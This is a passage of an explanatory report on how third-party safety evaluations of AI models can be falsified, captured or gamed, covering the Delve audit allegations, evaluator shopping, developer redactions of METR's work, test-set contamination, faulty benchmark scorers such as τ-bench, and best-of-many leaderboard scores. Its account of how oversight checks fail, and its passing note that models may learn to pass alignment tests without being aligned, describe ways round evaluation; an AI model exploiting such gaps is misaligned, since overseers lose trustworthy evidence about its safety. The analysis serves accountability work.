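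DeepDelver also found drafts that contained the auditor's verdict before the client had described its business. The drafts would be harmless if auditors later replaced this text with their own findings, but DeepDelver says the final reports match the drafts except for a digital signature. Even if they match, the text can't show whether an auditor did any testing before signing, though the audit firms' working papers could, if they exist.

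Delve's reported price was low, like the audit prices in Gujarat. DeepDelver says that Delve first asked for $15,000, then lowered the price to $6,000 and added a second certification and a 200-hour penetration test (a simulated attack by security experts). Even if the whole $6,000 went to the penetration test, that would be only $30 an hour. However, Delve had raised more than $30 million from investors, and start-ups often sell at a loss to win customers.

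Delve denies the allegations. Its *Response to Misleading Claims* says that Delve doesn't issue compliance reports and only provides an automation platform that helps customers meet the requirements. It says that independent licensed auditors issue the final reports, and that customers may bring their own auditor. In April, Delve said that the anonymous posts mixed fabricated claims with cherry-picked screenshots, and that every compliance platform uses policy templates.

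Delve's denial does not fully answer the allegation. Auditors could have issued every report, as Delve says, even if Delve had written the conclusions they signed. The serious allegation concerns a template for the auditor's findings, which differs from templates for a client's security policies.

### LiteLLM and the malware

LiteLLM makes a program that lets developers use more than 100 AI models through a single interface. Its website advertised two security certifications, SOC 2 Type II and ISO 27001. According to TechInformed, which cites TechCrunch, Delve had handled the earlier certification work.

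On March 24, 2026, five days after DeepDelver's post appeared, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM's software that could steal passwords and access keys. They were available for about 40 minutes before the site that distributes the software blocked them. LiteLLM traced the break-in to a security scanner that it used when preparing new releases. Attackers had already tampered with the scanner.

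A sound certificate would not by itself have prevented the malware attack, so the coincidence doesn't show that a bogus one let the malware through. Jeff Brown, a security expert quoted in IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), points out that a SOC 2 Type II report was never meant to guarantee security. It covers particular controls during a limited period, so a company can pass honestly in December and be breached in March.

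A good auditor might have reduced the damage. LiteLLM said the attack did more harm because its release passwords never changed, its systems shared an environment, and it had not fixed which version of the scanner to use. An auditor could have objected to any of these, and LiteLLM might then have corrected them. But the audit would have had to cover the right controls, the auditor would have had to notice the problem, and LiteLLM would have had to act on the advice. Nobody has shown that a different auditor would have stopped this attack.

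Six days after the attack, LiteLLM's chief executive, Dholakia, announced in *LiteLLM + Vanta* that the company would seek new certification, working with Vanta, a competitor of Delve, and finding independent auditors. LiteLLM later reported in *Our Updated SOC 2 Type 2 Report Is Available* that an independent auditor had validated the report and that the recertification was complete. The notice does not name the auditor or mention ISO 27001. Changing supplier after a public scandal is sensible whether or not the accusations are true, so it isn't an admission that the earlier certificates were false.

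Two plaintiffs are suing Delve, Mercor (a recruitment firm that lost data after the attack) and the company behind LiteLLM in a federal court in Texas. In an amended complaint dated April 5, 2026, they allege that Delve fabricated at least 494 compliance reports. That includes every SOC 2 report in the leak, even one that DeepDelver thought probably described the company's security accurately. As of April, no court had found any of the defendants liable, according to ComplianceHub.Wiki. Mercor was not a Delve customer, so the plaintiffs' case against Delve depends on Mercor's use of LiteLLM. If the case gets far enough, it could help settle how much a certifier owes to people who relied on its work without hiring it.

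### From smokestacks to AI models

Neither Gujarat nor Delve is a documented case of someone falsifying a safety evaluation of a frontier AI model. The τ-bench scoring fault that Chen measured badly inflated results, but it was an error. Even if no falsified evaluation ever came to light, that would be weak evidence that testers are honest. In Gujarat, 93% of plants met the particulate limit according to the audit reports, and the false reports came to light when someone went back and measured emissions.

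Duflo and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to other industries or countries. But the same incentives exist where an AI developer chooses and pays its evaluator and few outsiders can repeat the test. Reputation may restrain evaluators more in AI, because there are few of them and a scandal could ruin one. However, an evaluator with few customers also risks more by offending one of them. An evaluator with three clients loses a third of its business when one leaves, whereas a Gujarati auditor could look for another textile plant.

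Back-checks should be technically easier for AI in one respect, because a developer can store a model's weights unchanged and a second evaluator can then test exactly the same model. A plant's emissions change from day to day, so a visit two weeks later measures slightly different smoke. But the AI developer would have to give another outsider access, and the first evaluator would have to share its secret questions or let the second one write new ones.

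Using new questions in a back-check introduces random variation. Suppose two honest evaluators each ask a model 500 questions from the same large pool, and the model would get 90% of the whole pool right. Their scores will differ by more than about 3.7 percentage points roughly one time in 20. A back-check will almost certainly catch an evaluator who invents a 90% score for a model that would score 60%, but an evaluator who raises 89% to 90% to reach the pass mark is safe. Reusing the same questions or using more questions would reduce this variation, but back-checks would still be better at exposing large fabrications than small adjustments near the pass mark.

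There are also few frontier developers. If the six companies that signed the White House accord each had one audit a year, back-checking 20% of the audits would mean about one back-check a year, and an evaluator who falsified a single report would have an 80% chance of escaping it. A false pass for a leading model could also be worth much more than $50,000. If a developer were willing to pay $5 million for one, then at a 20% chance of detection the penalty would have to exceed $25 million, which many evaluators could not pay. Back-checking all six audits would lower the required penalty to about $5 million, if the back-checks were reliable and the back-checkers did not take bribes.

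## How can an evaluator be captured, and who should choose and pay it?

Anyone who controls an evaluator's income, selection, access to evidence or standing with officials and donors can influence its report without asking it to lie. Most reform proposals would take selection and payment away from the developer, as the Gujarat reform did. The developer would still control what the evaluator sees and publishes, and whoever took over selection could also favour particular evaluators.

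Back-checks, in which a second evaluator repeats the test, expose invented results but do little against capture. If the first evaluator picks an easy test and reports the score accurately, the second will get much the same score.

### When the developer pays

Suppose a chatbot refuses 95% of plain requests for dangerous help, 80% of requests that users disguise, and 60% of requests that users keep pressing. An evaluator could defend any of these tests as reasonable. If it hopes the developer will hire it again, it has a motive to test only plain requests, and it can do so without reporting any false numbers.

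Evaluators often make such choices because AI has few settled standards. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* quotes Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, as saying that she helps clients define what "good" means in every engagement. It makes sense to ask a hospital what it needs from a medical chatbot, but when the client is the chatbot's developer, it is helping to set the standard for its own product. Fathom adds that many evaluators have other commercial relationships with companies they might assess, and Chowdhury considers pure independence "nearly impossible" for now.

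The scope of an audit can have the same effect as the choice of test. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes a developer who hires a firm to examine a narrow set of controls and gets a favourable report that customers mistake for a broader endorsement. The White House accord doesn't define who may audit or what independence requires, so two companies could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. Schellman sells accredited AI audits and would benefit from stricter rules, but Desai is right about this gap in the accord.

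An evaluator that refuses fees can still have conflicts of interest. METR takes no funding from frontier developers, but according to its home page, they have provided access and tokens (the units in which companies meter AI use), which it uses for evaluations, research and engineering. Staff can also have personal interests, since a job at a leading AI company could be worth more to one researcher than an audit fee would be to the whole organisation. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, points out that one evaluator on METR's November assessment of Anthropic was in talks with Anthropic about a job. He links to METR's own disclosures, and METR deserves credit for making them.

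### When the developer chooses

Developers can get a misleading result even from evaluators who are all honest and indifferent to money. Suppose each evaluator has a 10% chance of passing a particular unsafe system, and their errors are independent. A developer who hires five of them and publishes only a favourable report succeeds unless all five fail the system. The chance of success is

1 − 0.9⁵ = 1 − 0.590 ≈ 0.41

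or about 41%. With three evaluators it would be 27%, and with ten it would be 65%. If the developer commissions five reports and gets at least one pass, then about four times out of five there is exactly one, and the other four reports say that the system failed. A confidentiality clause is enough to keep those four from the public.

Suppose again that 50 of 1,000 applicants are unsafe, and that safe systems always pass. If each developer gets one attempt, about 5 unsafe systems pass, and one certificate in 191 is a false pass. If developers of unsafe systems may try five evaluators, about 20 pass, and one certificate in 47 is false. In both cases, a hospital reading a certificate sees only a single honest report.

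This calculation assumes that the evaluators make mistakes independently. If all five ran the same test and always made the same mistakes, the chance of a pass would stay at 10% however many the developer tried. But a developer may not need extra attempts if it knows which evaluator is lenient. Suppose four evaluators each pass the unsafe system 5% of the time and the fifth passes it 30% of the time. The average is still 10%, but a developer who chooses the lenient one has a 30% chance and pays for only one report. Over time the lenient evaluator also gets more business, which puts pressure on the others to relax their standards.

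A partial remedy is to make evaluators register each engagement before testing starts and publish the result, whatever it is. The public would then see the four failures next to the pass. Registration helps much less when a developer picks the lenient evaluator first, because there are no failures to publish.

### Credit ratings before 2008

Credit rating agencies had both of these problems. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the bank that issued a complicated security usually paid for its rating, and it could consult several agencies before choosing one. These securities included collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), which pool loans or bonds and divide the income into slices. Investors in the safest slice are paid first, and that slice usually carried the top rating, AAA.

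Griffin and Tang (2012), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, examined 916 CDOs and found that a leading agency had often approved larger AAA slices than its own main model supported. The CDOs whose AAA slices most exceeded the model's figure later suffered the worst downgrades. Before April 2007, 91.2% of the AAA-rated CDOs met only the agency's default standard for AA, one grade lower. After accounting for both the larger slices and the looser default standard, Griffin and Tang concluded that the average AAA slice had only enough protection for a BBB rating, three grades lower.

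These figures don't prove that fees caused the generosity. The agencies also made bad assumptions about house prices, which analysts can do without any financial incentive. In *The Credit Rating Crisis*, Benmelech and Dlugosz (2009) found more direct signs of shopping. Slices rated by only one agency were more likely to be downgraded later, and their downgrades tended to be more severe. Issuers who discarded unfavourable opinions would produce this pattern, but so might issuers who had some other reason to use a single agency for their riskier securities.

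The agency in Griffin and Tang's study had a formal model, and the problem was the adjustments it made by judgement. An AI evaluator relies on judgement for much more of its work. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control, and that it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught a model to do well on alignment tests. An outsider who suspects that an evaluator is too lenient therefore has no accepted formula for checking its verdict.

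### When the developer controls access and redaction

METR's work at Anthropic is the clearest example of a developer's control over evidence. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR kept the equivalent of about 2.5 full-time employees inside Anthropic between August 12 and October 29, 2026. The team interviewed Anthropic staff about fifteen times and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens.

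METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and guessed that AI accounted for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. It would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times the old rate.

According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information and removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could share its broadest conclusions freely. It had also kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether the findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions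 were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

Anthropic's reason was that the information was confidential and could accelerate other AI developers. It gave the same reason when it refused to give the full report to a committee of the British House of Commons. In a letter of December 4, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, White (2026), called the information highly commercially sensitive and accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day, arguing that commercial sensitivity justifies not publishing material but doesn't justify refusing to share it with a parliamentary committee in confidence. He asked for a confidential copy by December 11.

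Byrne's distinction is good, although each additional reader makes a leak more likely. Anthropic's reason is also partly about safety, since publishing a way to speed up AI research could speed it up everywhere. But a company that cared only about staying ahead of its competitors would make the same redactions.

The missing evidence matters because the published numbers are consistent with quite different rates of progress. On Anthropic's version of a broad index of AI test scores, progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, according to Bot Mutiny. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. The difference may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to the tests than other companies' models. METR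 also reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Another expert might well have interpreted it differently, but almost no other experts can see it.

None of this makes METR a captured evaluator, and it has published criticism of Anthropic's work. In a May review, METR (2026) found that an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed their October review for METR or removed any part of it. But Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed no conclusions before publication. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, also had only minor redactions. Apart from exceptions noted in the report,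 the companies withheld nothing else that was important to its conclusions.

The public sees only the reviews that developers allow to be published. If a company vetoed a harsh review and the evaluator couldn't disclose the veto, the published reviews would look like evidence of openness. The right to disclose redactions and vetoes is therefore valuable, even when the evaluator can't reveal what the company removed.

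The public did learn something from METR's deep access. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below two. It described that estimate as more likely too high than too low, but also called it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from numbers in the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. "Less than two" accurately describes 1.97, but most readers would picture a smaller number. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

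A developer's strongest influence over an evaluator may be its power to decide whether to invite the evaluator back. An evaluator who loses a fee can look for another client, but only Anthropic can let an evaluator study Anthropic's unreleased models. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it. Anthropic has since done more than it had to, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) employee-like access for a METR team, along with work by SecureBio and Accenture. But Anthropic selected all of these evaluators, and the access remains voluntary.

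### When officials and donors have favourites

Governments and donors can also influence evaluators by deciding which ones get work, money or official attention. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some White House officials and AI executives consider the existing safety groups too close to the leading AI companies. Critics also object to some evaluators' ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Its donors have funded much of the research on catastrophic AI risk.

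Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, examines the twelve members of the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of outside evaluators that includes METR and Transluce. He says that, with a few exceptions, billionaires invest in AI companies and give to charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move among the companies, charities and evaluators. The head of one member organisation had previously advised OpenAI and directed the AI programme at a charity linked to effective altruism. Bak-Coleman applies METR's own test for conflicts of interest, which is whether a reasonable outsider who knew the full details would trust the assessment materially less. He asks how people would react if BP and Shell replaced the AI companies in this arrangement.

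Some ties are more personal. One of the lead outside investigators of a hacking incident involving OpenAI's agents is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to withdraw.

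According to Curi, METR replied that it takes no money from frontier labs and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. AI companies and safety officials add that the research community has always been small, and that people who have worked at these companies are well placed to test their models. That is true, and a good evaluation would be hard to staff entirely with strangers. But this doesn't address Gyges's point about accountants, who also work in a profession where people know each other.

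Critics often conflate two complaints about an evaluator's connections. Donors who fear an AI catastrophe might reward alarming findings, while friendships with a developer's staff might lead the evaluator to soften them. These biases would push in opposite directions, so readers can't tell from a list of connections whether an evaluator's reports are too harsh or too lenient. METR has published both alarming and reassuring findings about Anthropic, which is mild evidence against a strong bias either way. Its donors and friends could still affect which risks it chooses to study.

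Political favour has similar effects. An administration would have reason to prefer lenient evaluators if it wanted rapid AI development, or severe ones if it had been elected on fears about AI. It could influence evaluators without instructing them. If officials stopped working with groups that warned about loss of control, other evaluators would notice that such warnings were unwelcome.

### The evaluators' own rules

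The AI Evaluator Forum has tried to define independence. Its standard AEF-1, which Transluce's *Governance* dates to December 4, 2025, sets minimum conditions for third-party evaluations and comes with a checklist. Bak-Coleman quotes several clauses. The developer must not have organisational or financial control over the evaluator, and the evaluator must clearly disclose relevant conflicts of interest. The checklist includes a question about whether any of the evaluator's staff on the project also work for the developer or a direct competitor.

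Because the question uses the word "simultaneously," it misses past and prospective jobs. The METR evaluator who was in talks about a job could correctly answer no, and so could someone who had resigned from the developer the week before. Bak-Coleman cites a researcher who consulted for OpenAI and later coauthored a Transluce evaluation of an OpenAI model. The forum could close this loophole by changing one sentence. Scientific journals commonly ask about the recent past as well. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, for example, counts interests from the previous 48 months.

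Competitors are a harder problem because AEF-1 forbids the developer under evaluation from controlling the evaluator but does not expressly forbid a competitor from doing so, although the evaluator must disclose a competitor's shareholding. In November 2026, OpenAI named Goodfire as one of its embedded assessors. Anthropic had invested in Goodfire in April 2025. Nothing public indicates that Anthropic controls Goodfire, but if it still owns shares, it has a stake in a company that assesses its main rival. In similar cases, American heart associations sensibly let a panel member with ties to a competing manufacturer discuss a recommendation but not vote on it.

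The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter published in September, is more demanding. It would bar embedded evaluators from accepting any reward that depends on their findings and from doing other significant business with frontier developers. Evaluators would keep full editorial control and have the same level of access as a company's own highly privileged employees. Companies could make only temporary redactions, and only to protect critical interests such as security, privacy and intellectual property. The letter's conditions would also protect evaluators from retaliation, including by continuing their funding after an unflattering report.

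These conditions would help with payment, access and redaction if developers accepted them. But the exception for intellectual property is broad, and Anthropic could plausibly have used it for many of its November redactions, at least for a time. The conditions also would not stop a developer from choosing its evaluator. Bak-Coleman objects that AEF-1 allows an evaluator's donors to hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

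### Proposals to change who chooses and pays

BABL AI's *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance* explains that ISAE 3000, an international standard accountants use for audits outside finance, already distinguishes the party responsible for what is being examined from the party that commissions the examination. The commissioning party may be a regulator. The dispute is about who should commission AI evaluations.

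Fathom and its allies favour private verifiers who compete under a state licence. AI Frontiers disagrees with them but fairly summarises their argument that legislators understand frontier AI less well than the companies that build it, and that rules fixed in advance can't keep up with the technology. In their view, private verifiers are closer to the work, and competition should push them to improve their methods. Fathom also wants accreditation, rules on independence, and clear liability for evaluators. One of the experts it interviewed, Shea Brown of BABL AI, would build accreditation first, because clients can't tell which evaluators are competent.

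Competition improves products when customers want better ones, but a developer buying a safety certificate may prefer a quick, lenient evaluation. Competition then rewards leniency. Accreditation can exclude incompetent evaluators, but it did not prevent leniency in Gujarat, where auditors also needed certificates. The licence would have to give the state both the power and the information to remove lenient verifiers before customers reward them with more business.

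The Institute for Law & AI, which republished the essay from AI Frontiers, objects on these grounds to developers hiring their own certifiers. The essay proposes mandatory liability insurance instead. An insurer that underestimates a model's danger has to pay the claims, so it has a financial reason to commission an honest evaluation. That is a better incentive than a verifier's hope of repeat business. The developer would still choose its insurer and look for a low premium, but an insurer that charged too little would lose money.

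This works best for losses that an insurer can pay. Suppose the law requires $1 billion of cover, and a model has a 1% chance each year of causing $50 billion of damage. The expected damage is $500 million a year, but the insurer's expected payout is only $10 million, so it has a financial reason to care about only one-fiftieth of the expected damage. Insurance also can't do much about a catastrophe that leaves nobody able to claim.

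The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, assign them to audits, and fund them through an opt-in fee on the industry. This is close to the Gujarat reform, though the summary of the plan does not include that reform's back-checks. A developer could no longer shop around for an auditor or reward a lenient one by rehiring it. But because the fee is opt-in, a developer who disliked the clearinghouse's auditors could presumably stay out, and the clearinghouse would have a reason to keep its largest contributors happy.

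A proposal in Tech Policy Press would have frontier companies pool money in an assessment fund, which the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, would help to start. Pooling weakens the link between any one developer's fee and its test result. Pooling is a weaker safeguard if the companies share an interest in lenient testing and their own association helps to run the fund. Still, the proposal responds to a real problem, because charitable money has been unpredictable and too small to support the field.

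| Proposal | Payment | Choice of evaluator | Access and redaction | Favour from officials or donors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competing licensed verifiers | Developer still pays | Developer still chooses, from a licensed list | Depends on the licence | Officials control the list |
| Mandatory insurance | Insurer pays, out of premiums | Insurer chooses, but developer chooses the insurer | Insurer can refuse cover; the public may see nothing | Officials set the required cover |
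| Federal clearinghouse | Common pool pays | Clearinghouse chooses | Needs a separate legal right | Officials influence accreditation and assignment |
| Industry fund | Developers pay jointly | Depends on who runs the fund | Developer still controls both | The industry is the donor |
| AEF-1 and the open letter | No rewards that depend on findings | Developer still chooses | Strong limits, if the developer agrees | Disclosure of some ties |

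The column on access has the weakest entries. Even if an auditor is assigned independently and well paid by someone else, the developer can still influence the audit by choosing which documents to share. A reform would need to give the auditor a legal right to inspect models and records and interview staff, and let someone other than the developer settle disputes over redaction. A judge or regulator, for example, could read the disputed passage and tell whether it contains a dangerous technique or only a number that would embarrass the developer.

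Even an independent auditor with full access can be asked to check the wrong things. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) cites a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools but appears too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. The Center warns that a badly designed assessment system could miss the most consequential risks, neglect the harms that most affect people, or protect AI companies more than the public. The people who set an audit's scope therefore need as much scrutiny as those who choose the auditor.

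### When one body assigns every evaluator

The clearinghouse would concentrate influence that is now spread among several developers and donors. The Federation of American Scientists argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent and more exposed to partisan influence, and it proposes the clearinghouse partly as a response. But the clearinghouse would also be federal and under direct government oversight, so a president who could influence other agencies might influence this one too.

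A lottery would prevent officials from steering a particular developer to a particular evaluator, but they could still decide who is in the draw. If four of the same five evaluators pass an unsafe system 5% of the time and the fifth passes it 30% of the time, a fair draw gives the system a 10% chance of passing. That chance rises to about 13% if the accrediting body drops two of the strict evaluators, and to 30% if it drops all four, even though the draw itself is still fair.

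Officials could also use the system to punish developers. An administration in dispute with a developer could arrange for its models to be tested by an evaluator that fails nearly everything, including many safe models. The forced withdrawal of two Anthropic models in June gives developers some reason to worry about this. Letting developers choose their own evaluators would at least protect them from a hostile appointment.

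Several administrative rules would make such interference harder. One body could accredit evaluators and another could run the lottery. Funding could last for several years, so that officials couldn't cut it off after an unwelcome report, and a court could review any decision to remove an evaluator. The accrediting body could also publish each evaluator's pass rate and the reasons for every removal, so that people outside the government could at least see if strict evaluators were disappearing from the list.

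## What happens when test data, scoring programs or registers are compromised?

An honest, independent evaluator can still report a false pass. The model may have been trained on the test questions, or the scoring program may be wrong. The public may see only the best of many scores, or the developer may have changed the model since the test without changing its name. None of these requires a break-in, and most of the documented cases in AI involve mistakes or loose rules. The clearest example of the damage a break-in can do is from website security, where an intruder forged certificates at the Dutch company DigiNotar in 2011.

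### When the model has seen the test

Language models learn from large amounts of text, much of it copied from the web, so test questions posted online can end up in their training data. Researchers call this contamination. In 2020, OpenAI disclosed that it had tried to remove test questions from GPT-3's training text, but that a bug had left some in and retraining the model would have cost too much.

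Early experiments on the size of the effect mostly used tests in which the model chooses among given answers. In 2022, for example, Magar and Schwartz added a film-review classification test to a model's training text. Tests that require the model to write out a solution got less attention, although they are closer to how people use chatbots.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, trained dozens of small models from scratch to measure how seeing a test during training affects written solutions. They mixed between 0 and 3,162 copies of MATH, a test of 5,000 competition problems, into the training text. With 10 copies or fewer, the models solved almost none of the problems, about the same as models that had never seen the test. At around 100 copies, scores jumped to their maximum.

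The models had not learned any mathematics. When the researchers reworded the problems but kept the numbers, or changed the numbers but kept the wording, scores fell back to almost zero. Making the models choose their words more randomly roughly halved the scores of lightly contaminated models, but it cut those of heavily contaminated models by a factor of up to 40, presumably because one unexpected word can stop a model from reproducing a memorised solution.

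The largest of these models had 344 million weights, which is tiny by current standards. Larger models gained more from the same number of copies, so a frontier model might need far fewer than 100. But extra training on fresh text reduced the leak's effect, and developers use a great deal of fresh text. The experiment is good evidence that a leak can turn a very poor score into a near-perfect one, but evaluators can't use it to determine how many copies would do this for a commercial model.

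Rewording the requests is also an easy way to check whether a safety test has leaked. If a model refuses 98% of the original dangerous requests but only 70% of the reworded ones, the high score probably reflects familiarity with the test. If it refuses 98% of both, the result is less informative, because the developer may have trained the model on many versions of the same requests.

Test questions can reach the developer even if they are never posted online. An evaluator that tests a model on the developer's computers has to send the questions there, and the developer could save them to train the next version. One proposed solution is double-blind testing, in which secure hardware hides the questions from the developer and the model from the evaluator.

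### When the scoring program is wrong

The τ-bench fault described earlier meant that an agent that did no work and only said goodbye could be marked as having left the database in the correct state. A related fault in the same benchmark added the steps of the reference solution to the record of what the agent had done. Chen cites an audit of a public archive that found such additions in 1,523 of 2,334 records of airline tasks. In 58 records, the complete reference solution appeared although the agent had used no tools.

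Chen wrote eight checks for finding faults like these. Five are rules about how scoring should work:

- Scoring must leave the agent's work unchanged.
- Scoring the same work twice must give the same result.
- The order in which the program scores different pieces of work must not matter.
- If the program crashes, it must restore anything it changed and report the error.
- Once the agent has finished, its work must stay as the agent left it.

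The other three checks use cases with known answers. An agent that does nothing must fail, even if it outputs the right words. The reference solution and a correct answer in an accepted alternative spelling must both pass.

To see whether the checks worked, Chen planted seven kinds of defect in the scoring programs for three sets of tasks. Some kinds of defect would have partly escaped if a particular check had been missing:

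| Planted defect in the scoring program | Check needed to catch every detected version |
|---|---|
| Changes the agent's work and never restores it | Idle agent must fail |
| Restores the work only if nothing crashes | Restore and report after a crash |
| Restores the work but not the record of actions | No single one; several checks overlap |
| Gives results that depend on scoring order | Order must not matter |
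| Passes everything | Idle agent must fail |
| Ignores the state of the database | Idle agent must fail |
| Rejects correct answers in a different format | Alternative spelling must pass |

Chen made 21 versions of these defects and tried each on all three sets of tasks, for 63 cases in total. The defect measurably changed how the scoring program behaved in 57 cases, and the checks caught 54 of those. All three misses involved the same defect, in which the scoring program hides its own crashes, and the check for crashes recorded that it did not apply. None of the checks flagged the scoring programs without planted defects.

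The idle agent caught 15 cases that every other check missed, including scoring programs that pass everything, which are the most dangerous kind for a safety certificate. A safety evaluator could do something similar by testing a model known to be unsafe and checking that it fails. This takes little effort, and register operators could reasonably require it before accepting any result.

Chen invented the planted defects, so the fact that the checks caught 54 of the 57 isn't an estimate of how many unknown faults they would find. All the checks missed a real fault in τ-bench, which looks for the required number anywhere in the agent's reply, so a reply of 500 counts as correct when the right answer is 50. The checks also failed to transfer to a second benchmark, because an outside program could not reconstruct the correct final state from that benchmark's records.

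A simple way to test a scoring program is to check that the benchmark's own reference solutions pass. When Schaeffer and colleagues did this for the MATH benchmark, using a widely used tool from the research group EleutherAI, the solutions scored only about 70%. The researchers helped to fix the tool and warned that some scores from before August 23, 2025 may be wrong.

### When the answer key or the setup is wrong

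A scoring program can work perfectly and still mark correct answers wrong if the answer key contains errors. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems from experts in theoretical physics. The researchers initially thought that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had got several of them wrong. When they consulted the experts, all but one of these apparent mistakes turned out to be subtle errors in the experts' solutions. With the key corrected, the model had solved 49 of the 50.

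Older physics tests have worse answer keys. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports benchmark errors in 86 of 202 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, which experts wrote to be extremely hard. Leaving out the faulty questions raised GPT-5.6 Sol's average score from 47% to 79%. In a test of condensed matter theory, 30 of the 50 questions had errors, and correcting them raised the model's score from 61% to 87%.

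These errors made the models look worse than they were. Errors in a model's favour are harder to notice. Chandra and colleagues found the experts' mistakes because a very capable model's answers differed from the experts'. If the model had made the same mistake, nobody would have had a reason to check again.

A developer would have an incentive to report only the errors that lower its model's score on a safety test. Suppose a model deserves 89% on a 500-question test with a pass mark of 90%, and the answer key contains 20 errors, ten in the developer's favour and ten against. The errors cancel out, so the model scores 445 and fails, as it should. The developer then appeals only the ten answers that the evaluator wrongly marked as unsafe. The evaluator corrects them, which raises the score to 455, or 91%, and the model passes. To prevent this, the evaluator would have to review a random sample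 of the answers it marked as safe whenever it reviewed the ones the developer disputed.

Evaluators also make mistakes when setting up tests. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. AISI disclosed that a setup error had given the models extra access at the start. It had also deliberately switched off the models' cyber safeguards to measure what they could do without them.

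The extra access could only have made the models look more dangerous, so it could not have produced a false pass. An error in the opposite direction would be more worrying. If a tool that the model needs is broken, its attack fails, and the result looks much the same as if the model lacked the skill. Evaluators are also likely to investigate that reassuring result less carefully than they would a surprising success.

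### When the public sees only the best score

The website Chatbot Arena ranks models by showing visitors two anonymous answers and asking which is better. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined data from about two million of these comparisons and found that some developers could test many versions of a model privately and publish the score of only one. Meta tested 27 private versions in the run-up to its Llama 4 release. Google tested ten between January and March 2025, and academic laboratories tested none.

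Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, a developer with models on the leaderboard, and they acknowledge this. Cohere had an interest in showing that its larger competitors had an unfair advantage. But the paper's main experiment is simple, and its result is hard to dismiss.

The researchers submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model without telling the operator that they were the same. One scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four models between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so a 17-point gap is within the range expected by chance. A developer who published only the higher score would still have gained four places without improving the model. When the researchers submitted two different versions of a larger model, they scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them.

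The benefit of luck grows with the number of attempts, as it does for a developer who tries several evaluators. A margin of error of about 21.5 points implies a standard deviation of about 11. If luck follows a normal distribution, the better of two identical copies will on average score about 6 points too high (0.56 × 11), and the best of 27 about 22 points too high (2.0 × 11). Meta's 27 versions presumably differed, so Meta may well have picked one that people did prefer. The published score would then combine a real improvement with some luck, and readers couldn't tell how much of each. New votes after publication would gradually remove the effect of luck if the leaderboard counted them.

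Private testing also gives developers more of the site's prompts. Cohere's share of them rose from 5.9% to 19.4% when it went from one private version to three. Singh and colleagues then trained models on different amounts of Arena data. Increasing that data from zero to 70% of the training mixture raised the win rate on a related test from 23.5% to 49.9%, but brought limited benefits on other tasks. So a developer with many private versions has two ways to improve its ranking without building a much better model.

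The operator, then called LMArena, denied treating anyone unfairly, saying that any developer could choose to submit more models. It also argued that publishing scores for unreleased models made no sense, because the public couldn't try them. That is a fair reason for leaving those scores out of the main ranking, but LMArena could still disclose how many versions each developer had tried. Singh and colleagues wanted it to publish every score permanently and set a public limit on private versions, such as three at a time.

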